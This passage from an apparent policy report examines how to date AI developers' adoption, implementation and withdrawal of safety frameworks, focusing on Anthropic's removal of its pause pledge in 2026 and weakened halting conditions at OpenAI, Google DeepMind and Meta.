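The estimator assumes that the timing of checks is unrelated to the timing of adoption, which is reasonable for patients who have a check-up every six months. The assumption fails here because METR wrote its August 2024 comparison about companies that had already published. The lowest and highest shares don't depend on this assumption, and with so few developers they are safer to report. The estimator would be more useful if a tracker checked every developer on a fixed schedule and published each result.

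### When developers implemented their frameworks

Most of the intervals are much wider for the dates when the same companies implemented their frameworks. The main evidence is the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, in which Google DeepMind reported full implementation, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reported less than full implementation.

OpenAI can't have reached full implementation before 20 April 2026, the earliest day on which it could have answered, and its interval has no end date. Google DeepMind reported full implementation by 3 June 2026, but nobody recorded when its framework was last incomplete, so its interval has no start date. Its publication interval, by comparison, is less than a year long.

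If the answers from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still true on 3 June, the shares on that day were:

| List of companies | Published a framework | Fully implemented it |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Seoul signatories | 60% to 90% | 5% to 75% |
| Twelve publishers | 100% | 8% to 75% |
| Nine companies in the Index | 56% | 11% to 22% |

The lowest figure in each row of the last column depends only on what Google DeepMind reported about itself. The highest figures for the signatories and the publishers mostly reflect companies that the institute didn't survey, such as Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which may have implemented everything in their frameworks or very little. The range for the nine Index companies is much narrower because the institute asked all of them and four have no framework to implement. Only xAI's position is unknown among the nine.

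A new version can also reset the date from which implementation is measured. Google DeepMind's answer was about version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, so it doesn't show whether or when the company fully implemented version 3.0.

Full implementation is hard to date because a framework contains dozens of promises. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and publicly reported a few shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

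People could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had implemented its policy by then. Giving each promise its own row avoids that argument, and would also preserve the record of the late tests. Anthropic's new policy lengthened the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months to six, because Anthropic said the shorter limit led to rushed work. That may well be a sensible change, but tests that would have been months late under the first version could be on time under the second.

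The adoption of a specific safeguard can usually be dated more precisely than the adoption of a whole framework. The interval for Anthropic's weapons filters is less than eight months long, but nobody can date the company's implementation of its full framework to within a year.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

A framework can stay online for years even though an important promise has been removed from it, as happened with the pledges to pause development. A record of only the first adoption date would miss the removal.

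In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its first framework. GovAI also describes that version as committing Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As of May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

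Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
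| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these situations covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop if its own safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors were doing, but version 3.0 does not commit it to stopping in such a race. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies.

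In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This allows a pause but doesn't commit Anthropic to one, so it doesn't restore the old pledge.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

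Anthropic gives three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments have moved slowly on AI safety. One company may be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone. For this last reason, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

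The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. But it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the pledge anyway. The slow progress of governments and the difficulty of the highest security levels better explain what changed, since Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models became this capable.

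A reader who finds these reasons convincing should still record the pledge as withdrawn on 24 February 2026, because the status describes what the company promises, not whether the change was wise.

The same version added safeguards. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it released the first one with the new policy. The record for 24 February should therefore have separate rows for at least one withdrawal and one new safeguard.

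### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

According to the Future of Life Institute, three other developers have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, though their records are less clear than Anthropic's.

By August 2024, when METR compared the first three policies, OpenAI's framework included conditions for halting development. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other companies' models. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'.

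This clause changes the pledge indirectly. OpenAI still says it will halt development of a model at its critical threshold until it has adequate safeguards. But if competitors' conduct can lower the standard for "adequate", a halt could end sooner or never begin. A tracker that compared only the sentences about halting would miss this change.

Google DeepMind also had halting conditions by August 2024. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A reviewer for the institute judged in 2026 that the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, but didn't say which version of the framework did so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting development in December 2025, based on version 3.0.

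The company may have removed something in version 3.1, or METR may count any halting condition while the reviewer wanted a firm one. The record should list the pledge as weakened in February 2025 and, in one reviewer's opinion, void by 3 June 2026.

Meta wrote in its framework that if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development". METR quoted that passage in December 2025, when the current version was 1.1, dated 14 July 2025. Meta published a new framework on 7 April 2026, and a reviewer said in the summer that the company had backslid on pausing. Meta probably withdrew the commitment in April, but a tracker can safely record only that it did so between 1 December 2025 and 3 June 2026. To confirm the April date, the tracker should compare what the two frameworks say about stopping development.

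These companies' reasons are also less clear. OpenAI's clause implies that strict limits on its own models may achieve little if competitors release equally dangerous ones, and Google DeepMind's condition implies much the same. The institute doesn't report a reason from Meta.

All four companies had made a similar promise in Seoul in May 2024, with no exception for competition. That promise should have its own row, because a company doesn't withdraw a pledge it made to two governments by rewriting its framework. The company may have broken the pledge, but the tracker should record that separately from a withdrawal.

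### Why the record needs an exit date

Suppose the safeguard is a pledge to stop development when protections fall short, whatever competitors do. The record needs an entry interval and an exit interval for each of the four companies.

| Developer | Pledge in place by | Pledge weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 31 August 2024 | 15 April 2025 |
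| Google DeepMind | 31 August 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | 14 July 2025 | Between 1 December 2025 and 3 June 2026 |

On 31 August 2024, at least three of the four companies had such a pledge, and Meta might have had one too. Only two had one on 1 December 2025, and none did by 3 June 2026. A record with only entry dates would show all four companies as having a pledge on both later dates.

The formulas for the share need a small change once withdrawal is possible:

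- Lowest possible share = developers that had certainly adopted the safeguard by t and certainly still had it ÷ all developers on the list
- Highest possible share = developers that may have adopted it by t and had not certainly withdrawn it ÷ all developers on the list

If a court asked whether pledges to pause were normal in the industry, the answer would be different for late 2024 than for mid-2026. If a record showed only when developers adopted safeguards, and not when they dropped them, a developer could also misuse it to claim to follow an industry standard that its competitors had already abandoned.

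Exit dates depend on the definition as much as entry dates do. METR counted halting conditions at all four companies in December 2025 because it included conditional ones. By that looser test, Anthropic might still qualify today, since version 3.0 of its policy describes two situations in which it would delay.

The 2026 statements about pausing frontier development belong in the record as a new safeguard with the status "announced", not as a return of the old pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all of them want several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None offered to go first or said exactly what would trigger a pause.

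### Where to find old versions

Anthropic makes this work easier than most companies. Its policy page lists each version with its effective date and often includes a redline, a copy with the changes marked. But there is no redline for version 3.0, which removed the pledge to pause. The policy's change log has a paragraph justifying a revised footnote in version 2.2, while its entry for 3.0 contains only a description of the update as a comprehensive rewrite and a link to the announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line, so readers have to compare the important promises by hand.

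If a developer publishes no change log, outside projects can supply part of the record. The evidence sheets for the AI Safety Index list the framework version that the reviewers used, so comparing two editions shows which companies had changed their frameworks. The 2025 versions below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

| Developer | Version in November 2025 | Version in the Summer 2026 edition |
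|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, from 14 May 2025 | 3.2, from 29 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2, from 15 April 2025 | The same |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, from 22 September 2025 | 3.1, from 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | 1.1, from 14 July 2025 | 1.1, and a new framework from 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | The same |

OpenAI and xAI had the same text in both editions, so new wording cannot have caused any change in their safety framework grades.

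The sheets aren't a complete archive. Anthropic's version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the sheets list version 3.2. Anthropic has a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for legal requirements. If a promise disappears from one document, a tracker should look in the other before recording a withdrawal.

METR's list of frameworks is a good index to the companies' documents, but METR updates the page in place. After February 2025, for example, it moved NVIDIA from the companies without a framework to those that had published one, so checking the February list requires a saved copy. Public web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of many pages. The Future of Life Institute used a similar service, archive.is, to preserve the leaderboard from which it chose companies for the Index.

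AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, gives each document a summary and dates, but the dates also need checking. Its entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the policy as proposed on 19 September 2023 and enacted on 15 October 2024. Version 1.0 actually took effect on the first date, and version 2.0 replaced it on the second. A reader who took "enacted" to mean "adopted" would date the first safety framework almost thirteen months too late.

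Whichever archive a tracker uses, it should also save its own copies frequently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Weekly copies would have caught all five, but monthly copies could have missed version 3.1 or 3.2, each of which was in force for only 27 days.
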